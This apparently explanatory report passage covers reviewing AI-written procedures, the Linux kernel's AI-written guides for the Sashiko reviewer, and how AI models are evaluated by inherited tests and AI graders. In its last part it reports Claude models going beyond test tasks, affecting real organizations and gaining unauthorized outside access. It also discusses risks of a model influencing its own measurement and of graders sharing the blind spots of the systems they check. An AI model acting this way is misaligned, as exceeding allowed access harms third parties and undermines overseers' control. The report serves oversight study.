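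Purolea and Kingsland both adopted AI drafts with too little examination. Neither used the text to check an AI system, so these cases are evidence about adoption, not about the oversight of AI. The case of Bellingham, the Washington city whose chat logs Sanford studied, is a little closer to oversight. Its staff used ChatGPT to help write the city's draft policy on AI, according to Poynter's *Is your mayor using ChatGPT?* ChatGPT's involvement doesn't show that the policy is bad, but it makes a separate list of requirements more valuable.

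### Surveys of checking

Surveys mostly don't measure how often organizations examine such drafts. Transformer cites Gallup polling on AI use, which found that more than 40% of US public-sector employees used AI at work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024. The trade publication Compliance Week and konaAI, which sells compliance software, surveyed 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit for the *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026). More than 83% reported using AI tools, but only about 25% had a strong governance framework. The framework figure doesn't show how many firms examine drafts, because a firm may never apply even an excellent framework to a checklist, or may employ someone who reads everything despite having no framework.

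The consulting firm EY asked a question closer to this one in a US survey. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* that 47% of the AI decision-makers surveyed knew that their organization had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. EY sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits if companies worry about it. The figure counts organizations that did this at least once, so it doesn't show how often they do it.

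*Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026) reports that compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine. This is a correlation, and a team with too few staff might both skip checks and break rules. *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, 2026) also connects skipped checks with trouble, and points to the volume of regulatory change as a likely reason for them. Enhesa, a company that sells regulatory information, tracked 22,000 regulatory changes last year and 15,000 more so far this year. Enhesa gains customers when firms find the volume hard to manage, but the volume is real, and a team that has to keep up with it will be tempted to approve drafts quickly.

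None of these figures measures how often anyone compares a draft with a separate list of requirements. A company can check its own practice by counting how many of its last twenty adopted procedures have such a list and a named approver.

### When sign-off becomes a formality

A common objection to mandatory sign-off is that people soon sign without reading, and there is good reason to expect this. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, approvals without comment became more common as AI increased the number of changes. Purolea's quality unit already had a legal duty to approve its procedures, and that duty didn't prevent anything.

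Some requirements meant to enforce real review are easy to meet without reviewing anything. The AI Governance Institute recommends that a reviewer make at least one documented edit, comment or sign-off entry before anyone approves an AI draft. An auditor can easily verify this, but moving a comma would count as an edit. Signing off without reviewing the draft may also do more harm than leaving it unsigned, because later readers will assume that someone checked it.

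The objection is largely right about signatures, but it is less persuasive against approval in general, since a company can change the conditions under which people approve things. The first condition is time. Suppose an approver needs an hour to list 18 requirements, five minutes to compare the draft with each one, and half an hour to try the draft on two old cases. That makes three hours per draft. An approver who receives ten drafts a week would need 30 hours, and will sign most of them unread whatever the policy requires. The company can ask for fewer drafts, or it can reserve the full process for texts that let software pass or block work, determine which records are kept, or help decide whether an AI system may do more on its own, while a note on how to name files can take effect after a quick read.

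The approver, however senior, also has to know the subject or bring in someone who does. For a checklist on AI work, this usually means one person who knows the work and one who has seen how AI systems fail at it.

The approver also needs the power to refuse, and has little of it if they report to the person who wants the text or if the launch date is already public. A useful rule is that a procedure doesn't take effect until it is signed, so that delay never counts as consent. The approver should not be the person who prompted the model. That may be difficult to arrange in an organization as small as Kingsland's city hall, but a colleague from another department or a neighbouring city could look for omissions without being an expert in drafting.

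Finally, the approver writes down why they approved the draft, including what they compared it with, what was missing, and why any remaining gap is acceptable. Because a model could write a convincing explanation like this in seconds, the approver should also include something others can verify, such as an old case they tried the draft on and what happened.

The company can also check how often the approver returns drafts. If 15% of drafts have a fault serious enough to send back, an approver who catches all of them has about a 4% chance of approving twenty drafts in a row (0.85 to the power 20). Twenty straight approvals would then suggest that the drafts are unusually good or that nobody is reading them. To test the approver, the company can occasionally submit a draft with an important requirement removed.

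### An approval form

Suppose the clinic company plans to let an AI assistant answer patients' messages about bookings, with staff reviewing 50 of its conversations each week. A product manager asks a model for a checklist for these reviews and gets 12 items. Ruth Keller, the head of patient support, has to approve the checklist. Before seeing the draft, she and an engineer write a list of 13 requirements.

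| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Procedure and use | Checklist for the weekly review of 50 booking conversations |
| Source of the draft | A language model, at the product manager's request; provenance record attached |
| Separate list | 13 requirements by R. Keller and an engineer, from complaints, clinic contracts and the assistant's permissions |
| Accuracy | One error: the draft has staff delete conversations after 30 days, but the contracts require 12 months. Corrected. |
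| Missing requirements | The draft covers 9 of the 13. Added: messages that describe an emergency, conversations that patients abandoned, and bookings the assistant changed without confirmation. Left out: replies in other languages, because the assistant works only in English for now. |
| Local fit | The draft refers urgent cases to a "clinical safety officer", a post that doesn't exist here. Changed to the duty nurse at the patient's clinic. |
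| Trial | Two reviewers used the corrected list on 20 old conversations, five with seeded faults. They caught four. They missed a cancelled booking that the assistant had reported as moved, so the list now tells them to open the booking system. |
| Time spent | 3 hours 40 minutes, including the trial |
| Decision | First version returned. Second version approved for weekly reviews only, not for deciding whether the assistant may work with less supervision or for choosing its replacement. |
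| Reason | The trial found a fault that reading the conversations alone would not reveal, and the new item addresses it. The language gap is acceptable until the assistant answers in a second language. |
| Approver | Ruth Keller, who can withdraw the checklist at any time |

The draft and the list have nine requirements in common, so the estimated total is 12 × 13 / 9, or about 17, but together they contain only 16. Keller has some reason to think at least one requirement is still missing, so she asks a receptionist at one of the clinics to read the list before the first weekly review. The receptionist asks what happens when a parent books for a child, which nobody had thought of.

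## Running reviews with AI-written guides: the Linux kernel

At the clinic company, Ruth Keller had to approve the checklist before anyone used it. The Linux kernel's largely AI-written review guides mostly came into use without such approval, and developers have argued about them on public mailing lists. This makes the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the best-documented case of AI-written guidance entering a review process that also covers AI-assisted code. The record shows that a draft became the default and that there was an attempt to make it compulsory. It doesn't show anyone using the guides to decide whether to trust a new AI system, because the reviews assess code changes, not the models that helped write them.

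### Review by email

A kernel developer proposes a change by emailing a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove, to a public mailing list. Developers send related patches together as a series. Others reply with questions and objections, and the author revises and resends the series, sometimes many times. The kernel is divided into subsystems, such as memory management and graphics, and a file called MAINTAINERS lists the people responsible for each. When a subsystem's maintainer is satisfied, they apply the series to their own copy of the code, and from there it normally goes to Linus Torvalds, who runs the project.

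Reviewers' time is scarce. Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, argue that code review has always limited the speed of large open-source projects, and that better coding agents don't change this on their own. AI has also given reviewers more patches to check. In November 2026 Torvalds credited AI fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. The same outlet's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* describes a reviewer who quit because of the time lost to poor AI-written patches. Established, well-respected developers also use AI, and LWN's *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets* covers two large contributions from such developers.

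### What the guides contain

Chris Mason, a kernel developer at Meta, wrote a set of prompts for reviewing kernel patches with Anthropic's Claude. Other developers later used them with Google's Gemini models. The prompts include guides to many subsystems. Each guide lists facts that a reviewer needs and can't easily get from the patch. Many of these facts are invariants, conditions that the code must always satisfy. An invented example is "a caller must hold lock A before changing this list". A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. A patch that changes the list without holding the lock can look correct to someone who doesn't know the rule.

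In December 2025 Mason wrote on the kernel mailing list that he had recently removed most of the instructions about process to focus the prompts on how the kernel works. In January he added that he wanted each subsystem to own its guide. Maintainers had contributed the guides for the scheduler and a network file system, and others had been reviewed before he added them. If nobody in a subsystem wanted to own its guide, he would include only obviously correct details or run no reviews there.

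By April, ownership had not spread that far. Lorenzo Stoakes, a memory management maintainer, wrote that nobody was suggesting that models write kernel documentation. He firmly opposed the idea and had recently rejected some AI-written documentation for his own subsystem. Mason replied on April 3 that the subsystem guides were already "mostly AI generated", and linked to one on memory management. He agreed that people need to review any such text very closely, and expected them to find bugs and inaccuracies in the guides, but thought they were accurate enough to be of some use.

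Stoakes answered that he hadn't known. He was an expert on that guide's subject and had spent weeks debating the tool that used it. The guides were public and nobody had hidden their origin, but the person best placed to correct them evidently hadn't learned of it. Once he knew, he was tempted to start editing. Mason cheerfully admitted that he had posted the link for that reason and hoped Stoakes would correct all six memory-management guides.

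### How Sashiko uses the guides

Sashiko is an AI system that reviews kernel patches, named after a Japanese style of reinforcement stitching. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, announced it on March 17. Roman Gushchin works at Google, which paid for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the code. At launch Sashiko used Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others. It took Mason's prompts as its starting point and added a review process with several stages. The Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, the documentation for a later version, lists eleven:

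1. Seven stages examine the patch from different angles. They cover its overall purpose, whether the code does what the description promises, the order in which the code runs, memory and other resources, locks, security, and the handling of hardware.
2. The eighth merges duplicate concerns.
3. The ninth compares the remaining concerns with those that earlier stages dismissed, and keeps only the ones that survive a check against the code.
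4. The tenth verifies what is left, filters out false alarms and estimates severity.
5. The eleventh writes the report as a polite email with comments beside the relevant lines.

If a patch changes the list in the earlier example without taking lock A, the locking stage can catch the mistake as long as the guide includes the rule. Without the guide, the model has to infer the rule from the surrounding code, and may miss it or infer a different one. If the guide lists the wrong lock, the later stages may not help, because they also have to decide what the code is supposed to do.

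Sashiko can find a bug in one run and miss it in the next. Gushchin wrote most of the program with Google's coding agent. A mostly AI-written program can therefore use AI-written guidance to review an AI-assisted patch, although a human maintainer still decides whether to accept the patch.

### From a useful tool to a proposed rule

*Development tools* (Corbet, 2026), an article on the Linux news site LWN, reports that within two days of the announcement, some maintainers already expected authors to read Sashiko's reviews and respond to them. One was Andrew Morton, the senior maintainer of memory management. On March 21 he said he would wait to accept a patch series until Sashiko could apply it to its copy of the code and the authors had then resolved or "convincingly refuted" all of its questions. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* describes how this turned a discussion about tidying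 one function into a dispute over the subsystem's whole review process.

Stoakes objected at once. He had just worked a 13-hour day revising three patch series, and Sashiko couldn't apply two of them even though they applied to the actual memory-management code. In a longer reply on March 24, he argued that a model can produce comments indefinitely, but already overloaded maintainers have to judge them. He also argued that the kernel gives people authority over a subsystem after they have shown good judgment, while Morton's rule would give Sashiko similar authority before it had earned that trust. He wanted Sashiko to be a tool for maintainers rather than a gatekeeper. Another developer, Pedro Falcato, found it almost insulting that a patch would have to satisfy an AI when nobody required a review from the human experts.

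Morton defended the tool by saying that the first rule is "don't add bugs", and the tool finds them. He argued that if even half of its reports were right, all of them would be well worth checking, and that it would be better to merge less code with fewer bugs. He disputed the claim that much code went in without human review, and said he was still working out how best to use the tool.

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Stoakes later wrote that he was strongly in favour of AI code review and expected it to catch many more bugs sooner. Morton makes a good case for reading the reports, because an undetected kernel bug can do far more harm than an hour's delay. His case for blocking a patch series that Sashiko can't apply is much weaker, since the fault may be Sashiko's, as it was with Stoakes's work. It is also unclear who must be convinced before a comment counts as "convincingly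 refuted". If the patch author must persuade Morton every time, each wrong comment takes up at least two people's time.

Gushchin also thought it unreasonable to require authors to deal with every issue in a model's review, partly because the output changes between runs, but reasonable to require it for critical and severe problems. Practices differ between subsystems, and he hoped each would write its expectations into its prompts.

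Some subsystems began to write rules for using the reviews. In April, Park (2026), in *[PATCH] Docs/mm/damon/maintainer-profile* proposed a short guideline for DAMON, a part of memory management that monitors how programs use memory. It encourages patch authors to read the AI review and reply with their opinion, preferably without copying in people who don't care about AI reviews. The guideline is optional, though the maintainer may ask about anything in the review. This seems a sensible default for a tool with a disputed error rate, because the replies provide evidence that could justify a stricter rule later.

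### What has been decided since

The guides are kept in a separate project, outside the kernel's source code. At a summit for storage and memory developers in May 2026, there was support for moving them in. Fuad Tabba, who works at Google and wrote two of the guides, notes that the summit didn't settle what standard the guides must meet or who answers for them. In *Citation Needed* (Tabba, 2026), a proposal for the Linux Plumbers Conference that October, he writes that either the guides enter the kernel as code, with owners and checks, or they stay as they are.

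The timetable in LPC's *AI-Assisted Open Source Development MC* (2026) put his talk in Gushchin's session on October 6, followed by an open discussion about Sashiko. No decision from that session is known, and neither is any kernel-wide rule that a patch must satisfy Sashiko.

Meanwhile, developers have come to rely on the tool's reviews, though it is still unsettled who answers for the guides. Another speaker at the conference, Righi (2026), in *Boro*, calls Sashiko the "de facto standard" for reviewing patches posted to the mailing lists. Ferreira (2026), in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*, reports that in July, after another argument about Sashiko, Torvalds said that AI tools were clearly useful and that Linux was not an anti-AI project. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that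 in August the developer Jakub Kicinski announced that there was now a budget for reviews with Meta's models.

Posch also reports that in October the maintainers decided to drop the kernel disclosure rules' requirement for an "Assisted-by" line on AI-assisted changes. That decision makes it harder to find out whether Sashiko and its guides work as well on AI-assisted patches as on others, because researchers could have used the line to separate the two groups.

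### Why the accuracy figures differ

Developers have given very different figures for how often Sashiko is right, partly because they were counting different things.

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 85% true, 10% false | Gushchin, from 1,500 threads | Whether Sashiko was right, across many discussions |
| False alarms "well within 20% range" | Linux Foundation | A limited number of reviews checked by hand; most of the false alarms were debatable |
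| About 60% | Morton | Reviews that identified a real bug |
| "50% noise" | Stoakes | His experience in memory management, counting irrelevant comments as noise |
| "About .500" | Matthew Brost | His impression of reviews of graphics patches |

*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (Exelbierd, 2026) gives the 60% figure, along with Stoakes's objection that it counts reviews and not individual comments. The difference matters to a patch author who has to answer every comment. If 100 reviews contain two comments each, and 60 of the reviews identify at least one real bug, then anywhere from 60 to 120 of the 200 comments could be correct, or 30% to 60%.

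Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, downloaded Sashiko's reviews of 406 sets of memory-management patches. Of these, 252 had at least one finding. He sorted the findings in 204 of those reviews with a program that searched for telltale phrases. About 72% of the findings concerned the submitted patch, 12% its interaction with existing code, and 9% bugs that were already there. The program couldn't classify the rest. He expected Sashiko to report the same old bugs repeatedly, but found almost no repetition.

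Four in five reviews mentioned no old bugs. In the rest, old bugs took up an average of 28% of the text, so about one author in five received a substantial report on somebody else's mistake, which Morton's rule would have required them to answer. Exelbierd didn't judge whether the findings were correct, so his data can't settle the main disagreement.

A comment can also be true without being useful. In a hypothetical set of 100 comments, 50 might identify bugs worth fixing, 35 might be true but trivial or irrelevant to the patch, 10 might be wrong and 5 might be unclear. Someone counting true comments would report 85% true and 10% false, while someone counting useful ones would report 50% noise. Gushchin's and Stoakes's figures could both be right this way, but only if many comments are trivial, because Exelbierd's old bugs make up just 9% of the findings.

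Other explanations are possible too. Stoakes was judging one difficult subsystem in the tool's first weeks, while Gushchin drew on many more discussions. A count from email threads also depends on what people choose to write. Authors may fix the code without replying if they agree with a comment, or ignore the comment if they think it is nonsense, so it's hard to know which way the missing replies would move the result.

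Brost told Morton that even Sashiko's wrong comments were generally helpful, because they questioned assumptions in the patches. Morton replied that he would be happy with a lot less than 50%. The arithmetic partly supports him. If checking a comment takes 20 minutes, finding one genuine problem takes about 24 minutes when 85% of comments are genuine and 40 minutes when half are. That is a tolerable amount of time to spend avoiding a kernel bug, but it becomes less tolerable when convincing false alarms take much longer to disprove than ordinary ones and the same few maintainers have to do the checking.

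### The test on 1,000 past bugs

The figures above measure how many of Sashiko's comments are right. Gushchin's announcement also gives the share of known bugs that Sashiko finds. Kernel developers mark a repair with a line that begins "Fixes:" and identifies the earlier change that caused the problem. Gushchin used these lines to collect 1,000 recent bugs, without filtering them, and Sashiko found 53%. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about three percentage points either way. Some of the bugs, such as certain build failures and performance problems, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading code, so no reviewer could find them all.

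He pointed out that human reviewers had missed all 1,000, but this follows from how he chose the sample, since a bug that reviewers catch never needs this kind of repair. If patches arrived with 5,000 bugs and people caught 4,000 of them, Sashiko could find 530 of the remaining 1,000 and still be a poor substitute for people, because it might miss many of the 4,000 they caught, which the test didn't measure. The Linux Foundation's documentation suggests that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level. The test shows only that it catches many bugs people miss, which is a good reason to use it alongside human reviewers.

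The test also can't measure false alarms because it includes no correct patches. Gushchin asked for a set of well-checked commits for that purpose. The test leaves out undiscovered bugs too, including any that people and models both tend to overlook. Some of the fixes may have been in the model's training data, which would make those bugs easier to find, though using recent fixes reduces that risk.

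The main problem with using this test to judge the guides is that it doesn't isolate their effect. Sashiko's score rose from the low 30s to the low 50s over a couple of months, and Gushchin credits a combination of better models, a better review process and better subsystem prompts. The kernel developers could measure the guides' effect by running the same model on the same bugs with no guides, with the original AI drafts, and with guides corrected by experts. They would also need to include sound patches to measure the effect on false alarms. No known study has done this, so nobody can say how much of the 53% is due to the guides, or how much higher it would be if people had written them all.

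### Two ways a guide goes wrong

Tabba wrote the guides for two demanding areas, the arm64 processor architecture and KVM, which runs virtual machines. He reports that the guides catch real bugs in live reviews, but that one claim in them was wrong from the start and another became wrong when the code changed.

The invented invariant about lock A could be wrong because the list has always needed lock B, or out of date because the developers switched from A to B last month. Either way, Sashiko may report correct code as a bug, and the author will probably complain. It may also approve code that still uses lock A, and nobody will complain until the kernel crashes. Complaints from authors are therefore a poor way to discover what a guide causes the reviewer to miss.

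Gaps in a guide can also cause trouble because, Tabba explains, the model fills them by guessing. Sashiko has reported violations of hardware rules that don't exist, and another maintainer, Marc Zyngier, complained that such reports are plausible enough to take real effort to disprove. Tabba argues that a false report does more harm than a missed bug, because enough false reports will make people ignore the tool. That may be true of minor bugs, but it is hardly true of serious security holes.

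He proposes two familiar remedies. The first is to cite the hardware specification or the source code for each claim, so that anyone can check it. The second is to give each rule a regression test, using a real patch whose correct verdict people already know. For a rule about lock A, this might be a patch that omitted the lock and had to be fixed. Whenever someone edits the guide, they rerun the review on that patch to see whether it still catches the mistake.

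Citing protects better against a claim that was never true, because anyone who looks for the source will find that it doesn't exist. Pinning may not catch a claim that has gone out of date. The old patch belongs with the old code, where lock A was correct, so the test will still pass. To catch an outdated claim, the owner also needs a recent patch as a test, or a program that warns when the cited lines of code change. Tabba planned to show in his talk how citing and pinning had affected the failures in his own guides, but his written proposal doesn't include the results.

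He also notes that there is no automatic check that a model with a correct guide still reaches the right verdict, a problem neither remedy solves. Because the output varies, a single run proves little. A rule that works only half the time has a 50% chance of passing one run, but about a 3% chance of passing five in a row. Each pinned patch therefore needs several runs, and someone has to repeat them when the model changes. The day after Sashiko's launch, Gushchin told Stoakes that he and Mason were using different models and tools and could barely test each other's setup.

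Kicinski runs several models on each patch to weed out invented findings. This should help when a model guesses at a rule, since different models are less likely to invent the same one. It won't help much when a guide contains a wrong claim and all the models read that guide.

### Documentation that nobody had written

The case for the guides is stronger than their errors might suggest, partly because they fill gaps in the kernel's documentation. Theodore Ts'o, a longtime kernel developer, noticed in December 2025 that Mason's prompts recorded some invariants that the documentation didn't. Corbet, who maintains that documentation, has similarly described the guides as documentation people had never written. Stoakes explained that the developers who know enough to write it are too busy, and that years of encouragement haven't changed that. An expert who doesn't have a week to write documentation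 may still have an hour to correct a draft.

Sean Christopherson, a KVM maintainer, passed on and strongly supported someone else's suggestion to put the factual parts in the kernel's ordinary documentation. Experts already review that documentation and can update it along with the code, and people can read it too. Gushchin agreed, and hoped to generate prompts from the documentation by leaving out whatever the models already know. Stoakes saw that documentation would take longer to write than prompts because it would get more scrutiny. But less scrutiny is a weakness in a text that determines what a reviewer reports. Stoakes had warned in January that documentation with subtly wrong invariants is worse than none, and suggested that expert maintainers sign off on it.

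The reviews have also helped individual developers. Stoakes found bugs in his own patches through Sashiko in its first days, though he thought it noisier than Mason's prompts with Claude. Paolo Bonzini, another KVM maintainer, wrote in the LWN comment *Everyone insane or what?* (2026) that Sashiko found six things worth changing in a recent series of his, including a few small bugs and places that needed better comments. Most developers he had talked to found the rate of false alarms acceptable. He compared the false alarms to the questions a human maintainer asks about code that turns out to be fine.

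These are the impressions of a few developers, but they know the code well, and one of them is the tool's most persistent critic. Corbet's reservation is that the reviews depend on companies donating expensive model time. He hopes developers will still be able to review code themselves when the donations end.

### A routine for AI-written guides

The kernel developers haven't agreed on a routine, but their proposals fit together quite well. A smaller organization, such as the clinic company, could base its own routine on them.

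1. **Give each guide an owner.** Tabba wants a named owner for each subsystem's guide, separate from the maintainer of the code, and has offered to go first. The company should do the same, and tell the owner if a model wrote the draft. Until a guide has an owner, it should contain only facts that are easy to verify, and its findings shouldn't block any change.
2. **Show which claim a finding relies on.** If the AI reviewer reports a missing lock, the report should link to the line in the guide and its source. The author can then see whether the guide is wrong or the model misapplied it, and the owner knows what to correct.
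3. **Let authors answer briefly.** Stoakes suggested a simple tick or cross beside each comment. Two more answers would be useful, "true, but an old problem" and "true, but not worth fixing". The company can demand an explanation for serious findings only. An old problem goes to the team that owns the code.
4. **Have a person settle disputes.** This should be someone who knows the code, and they should have a deadline, so that an unanswered question doesn't block a change indefinitely. If the guide is at fault, its owner corrects it before the next review.
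5. **Keep a log of overruled findings.** The log records who overruled each one and why.

Mason has said that he doesn't want anyone to change code just to appease the reviewer. Authors may be tempted to, because rewriting a correct line may take two minutes and arguing about it an hour. But the needless change can introduce a bug, and in the records it looks as if the author accepted a valid finding. The tool then appears more accurate than it is, and the guide's owner never learns that the finding was wrong. The best protection is to give authors a quick way to reject a finding.

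A log for the clinic company's booking software might contain these entries:

| Finding | Ruling | Cause | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment times must use the clinic's local time | Wrong | The guide is out of date; the software switched to a universal time in May | The owner corrects the claim and adds a patch from after May as a test |
| A search exposes patients' names | Wrong | The guide is correct, but the model misread the code | None, unless it happens again |
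| A reminder can go out twice | True, but an old problem | The reviewer read the surrounding code | The reminders team takes over |
| Cancelling a booking doesn't free the room | Overruled as wrong; reversed after a clinic complained | The person who overruled it checked only one kind of room | The team repairs the fault and adds it to the tests |

The owner can check the log each month for claims that repeatedly cause trouble. Someone else should recheck a sample of the overruled findings, because people tired of false alarms sometimes dismiss a real problem, as in the last row.

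The log doesn't include faults the reviewer never reported. To find those, the company can start from bugs found after a change had passed review. For each one, the owner checks whether the guide covered that kind of fault correctly, wrongly or not at all, and adds the faulty change to the tests. The company should also plant a few known faults in code where the guide has no relevant rule, since a reviewer who relies on the guide is most likely to miss those.

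## Judging a new AI system by inherited procedures

The kernel's review guides are for judging patches. An AI developer deciding whether to release a new model, or a customer deciding how far to trust it, is judging the system itself. Much of the procedure they use is usually older than the system, as it was when the clinic company scored a stronger coding agent against its old checklist.

### What carries over from the last model

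A large developer usually starts from a written safety framework, which lists the dangers the developer worries about and the levels of ability or risk, called thresholds, at which it promises to take stronger precautions. Before a release, staff run suites of tests on what the new model can do and how it behaves. Graders, often models themselves, score the results. Staff compare the scores with the thresholds and with the previous model's scores. They then write a system card, which describes one model, or a risk report, which can cover several. Outside evaluators may run their own tests or review the developer's reasoning.

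Tests, graders, thresholds and report templates can outlast the model they were made for, and so can arguments. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its newest models, based partly on its experience with earlier ones. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.) It is sensible to use that experience, and Anthropic gives three other reasons for the claim. But such evidence is weakest when a new model differs sharply from the old ones, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

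There are good reasons to reuse a test. If the clinic company writes fifty new tasks for every agent, it can't tell whether this year's agent is better than last year's or only had easier tasks. A threshold that a developer set before seeing any results is also harder to adjust to fit them. The August report describes changes that Anthropic had made to two thresholds in its safety framework, one for AI that automates AI research and one for AI that helps with biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold can be right, but the developer should apply both versions to the new model so readers can see whether the change affected the conclusion.

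Test settings carry over too. They are easy to overlook, but the same setting is more dangerous when the model under test is a more capable hacker. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was standard for its cyber tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access is no longer standard in these tests.

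In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, although they had been told they had no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to tests that one evaluation partner had built and misconfigured. One incident happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

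### Where models wrote or graded the tests

Language models have been writing tests for other models since at least 2022, when Perez, Ringer and colleagues used them to generate 154 sets of test questions for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Paid raters found the questions highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the models' labels for which answers showed the behaviour being tested. The tests also found problems, such as larger models more often repeating a user's own opinions back to them. But the raters judged only the questions they were shown, so they couldn't notice a kind of behaviour that no question covered.

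Models have also helped with their own testing. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 discloses that staff under time pressure used the model to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. Anthropic noted the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tools used to measure it. The August risk report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

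In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. They disclose that AI agents, including three of the five under test, helped write the evaluation code, analyse the results and prepare the paper. Human experts supplied the problems, though some of the experts had used AI tools to solve them. The researchers had every agent give its answer as numbers, which software could compare with the experts' answers. They decided against using a model as the grader because it would have added a source of error.

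Anthropic's search for the four incidents shows how much can depend on how a model reads transcripts. Anthropic first ran an AI-driven search over roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found the fourth incident in that set while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

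Finding the four known cases again is a useful check, but four is a small number. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). People also discovered the original omission while gathering transcripts for a different purpose, not by repeating the search.

These disclosures rarely make clear who decided what to look for. In its account of the scan, Anthropic says that Claude read the flagged transcripts but doesn't say who wrote Claude's instructions. Chandra and colleagues don't specify in their acknowledgment what each agent contributed. For someone looking for omissions, who wrote the criteria matters more than who applied them. None of these cases shows that a test proposed by a model became the standard for accepting a later model.

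### The arithmetic of shared misses

A shared miss is a fault that both the system and the check on it fail to catch. Suppose each misses a fault with probability *p*. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability *p*². But if a similar model wrote the check, or both learned from similar text, their misses will tend to coincide. The correlation *r* measures how strongly, from 0 when the misses are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. The probability that both miss is then

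*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Correlation *r* | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.43% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.02% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.00% |

At a miss rate of *p* = 0.1, a correlation of *r* = 0.5 makes shared misses five and a half times as common as they would be if the misses were independent. The correlation also reduces the benefit of better models. When both miss rates fall from 10% to 2%, shared misses become 25 times rarer if the misses are independent, but only about five times rarer if *r* is 0.5.

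The same formula shows why a check can look better in a trial than it is in use. The check is there to catch faults the system has missed, and it misses each of those with probability *p* + *r* × (1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, that is 55%, so a grader that catches 90% of faults in general would catch only 45% of those the system had missed.

The clinic company can estimate *r* with seeded faults. Suppose it plants 200 and asks the agent and the grader to look for them separately. Each misses 20, including 11 that both miss. Then *r* = (0.055 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.5. The estimate is rough because it depends on the 20 faults the agent missed. The grader caught nine of them, or 45%, but its true catch rate on such faults could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds.

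### How alike different models' errors are

Using a grader from another company may reduce *r* less than people expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so two models guessing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

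*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. When models acted as graders, they favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own.

The 60% figure measures how often two models that both fail give the same answer. It is not a value of *r*, which measures how much the models tend to fail on the same questions. When *r* is high, the second model often fails to catch the first one's mistake, and if their wrong answers match, the mistake looks confirmed to an evaluator.

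In more recent tests by Chandra and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, which come from different developers, made the same mistake on a problem about a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. Both used formulas from a published paper on a similar five-dimensional problem without adapting them. In a second trial without web access, these two models and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all calculated lengths where the problem required areas. If an evaluator had asked one of these models to check another's answer, the checker could easily have approved the mistake.

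The two strongest agents had few failures to compare. With web access, GPT-6 Astra failed one problem and Opus 5.5 failed four, including the one that Astra failed. If their failures were independent, they would have an average of 0.08 shared failures across the 50 problems. The formula, adapted for unequal failure rates, gives *r* ≈ 0.48. But this estimate depends on a single problem, which no agent solved and whose solution required a loose reading of the question. The clinic company can't use it to determine how similar two models would be at reviewing booking software.

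A different kind of check may help more than a review by another model. In Computer Architecture Today, Vijay Janapa Reddi of Harvard describes ArchAgent, an AI system that designs rules for managing a processor's short-term memory. Two of its designs scored well in a standard simulator, but only one was a real improvement. The other scored well because the simulator lost some of the data it should have written to memory, so the work seemed to take less time. The simulator's safeguard against this was switched off in the version that ran fastest. The researchers found the problem by inspecting the design themselves. Reddi recommends at least one check that played no part in selecting the result, such as a second simulator or unseen workloads, because an automated judge can miss the same errors as the system it reviews.

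### When the answer key is wrong

An old procedure can fail a good system as well as pass a bad one. When Chandra and colleagues first marked their tests, several of GPT-6 Astra's answers seemed wrong. They consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, and the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers to these problems all turned out to be right, and its final score with web access was 49 out of 50.

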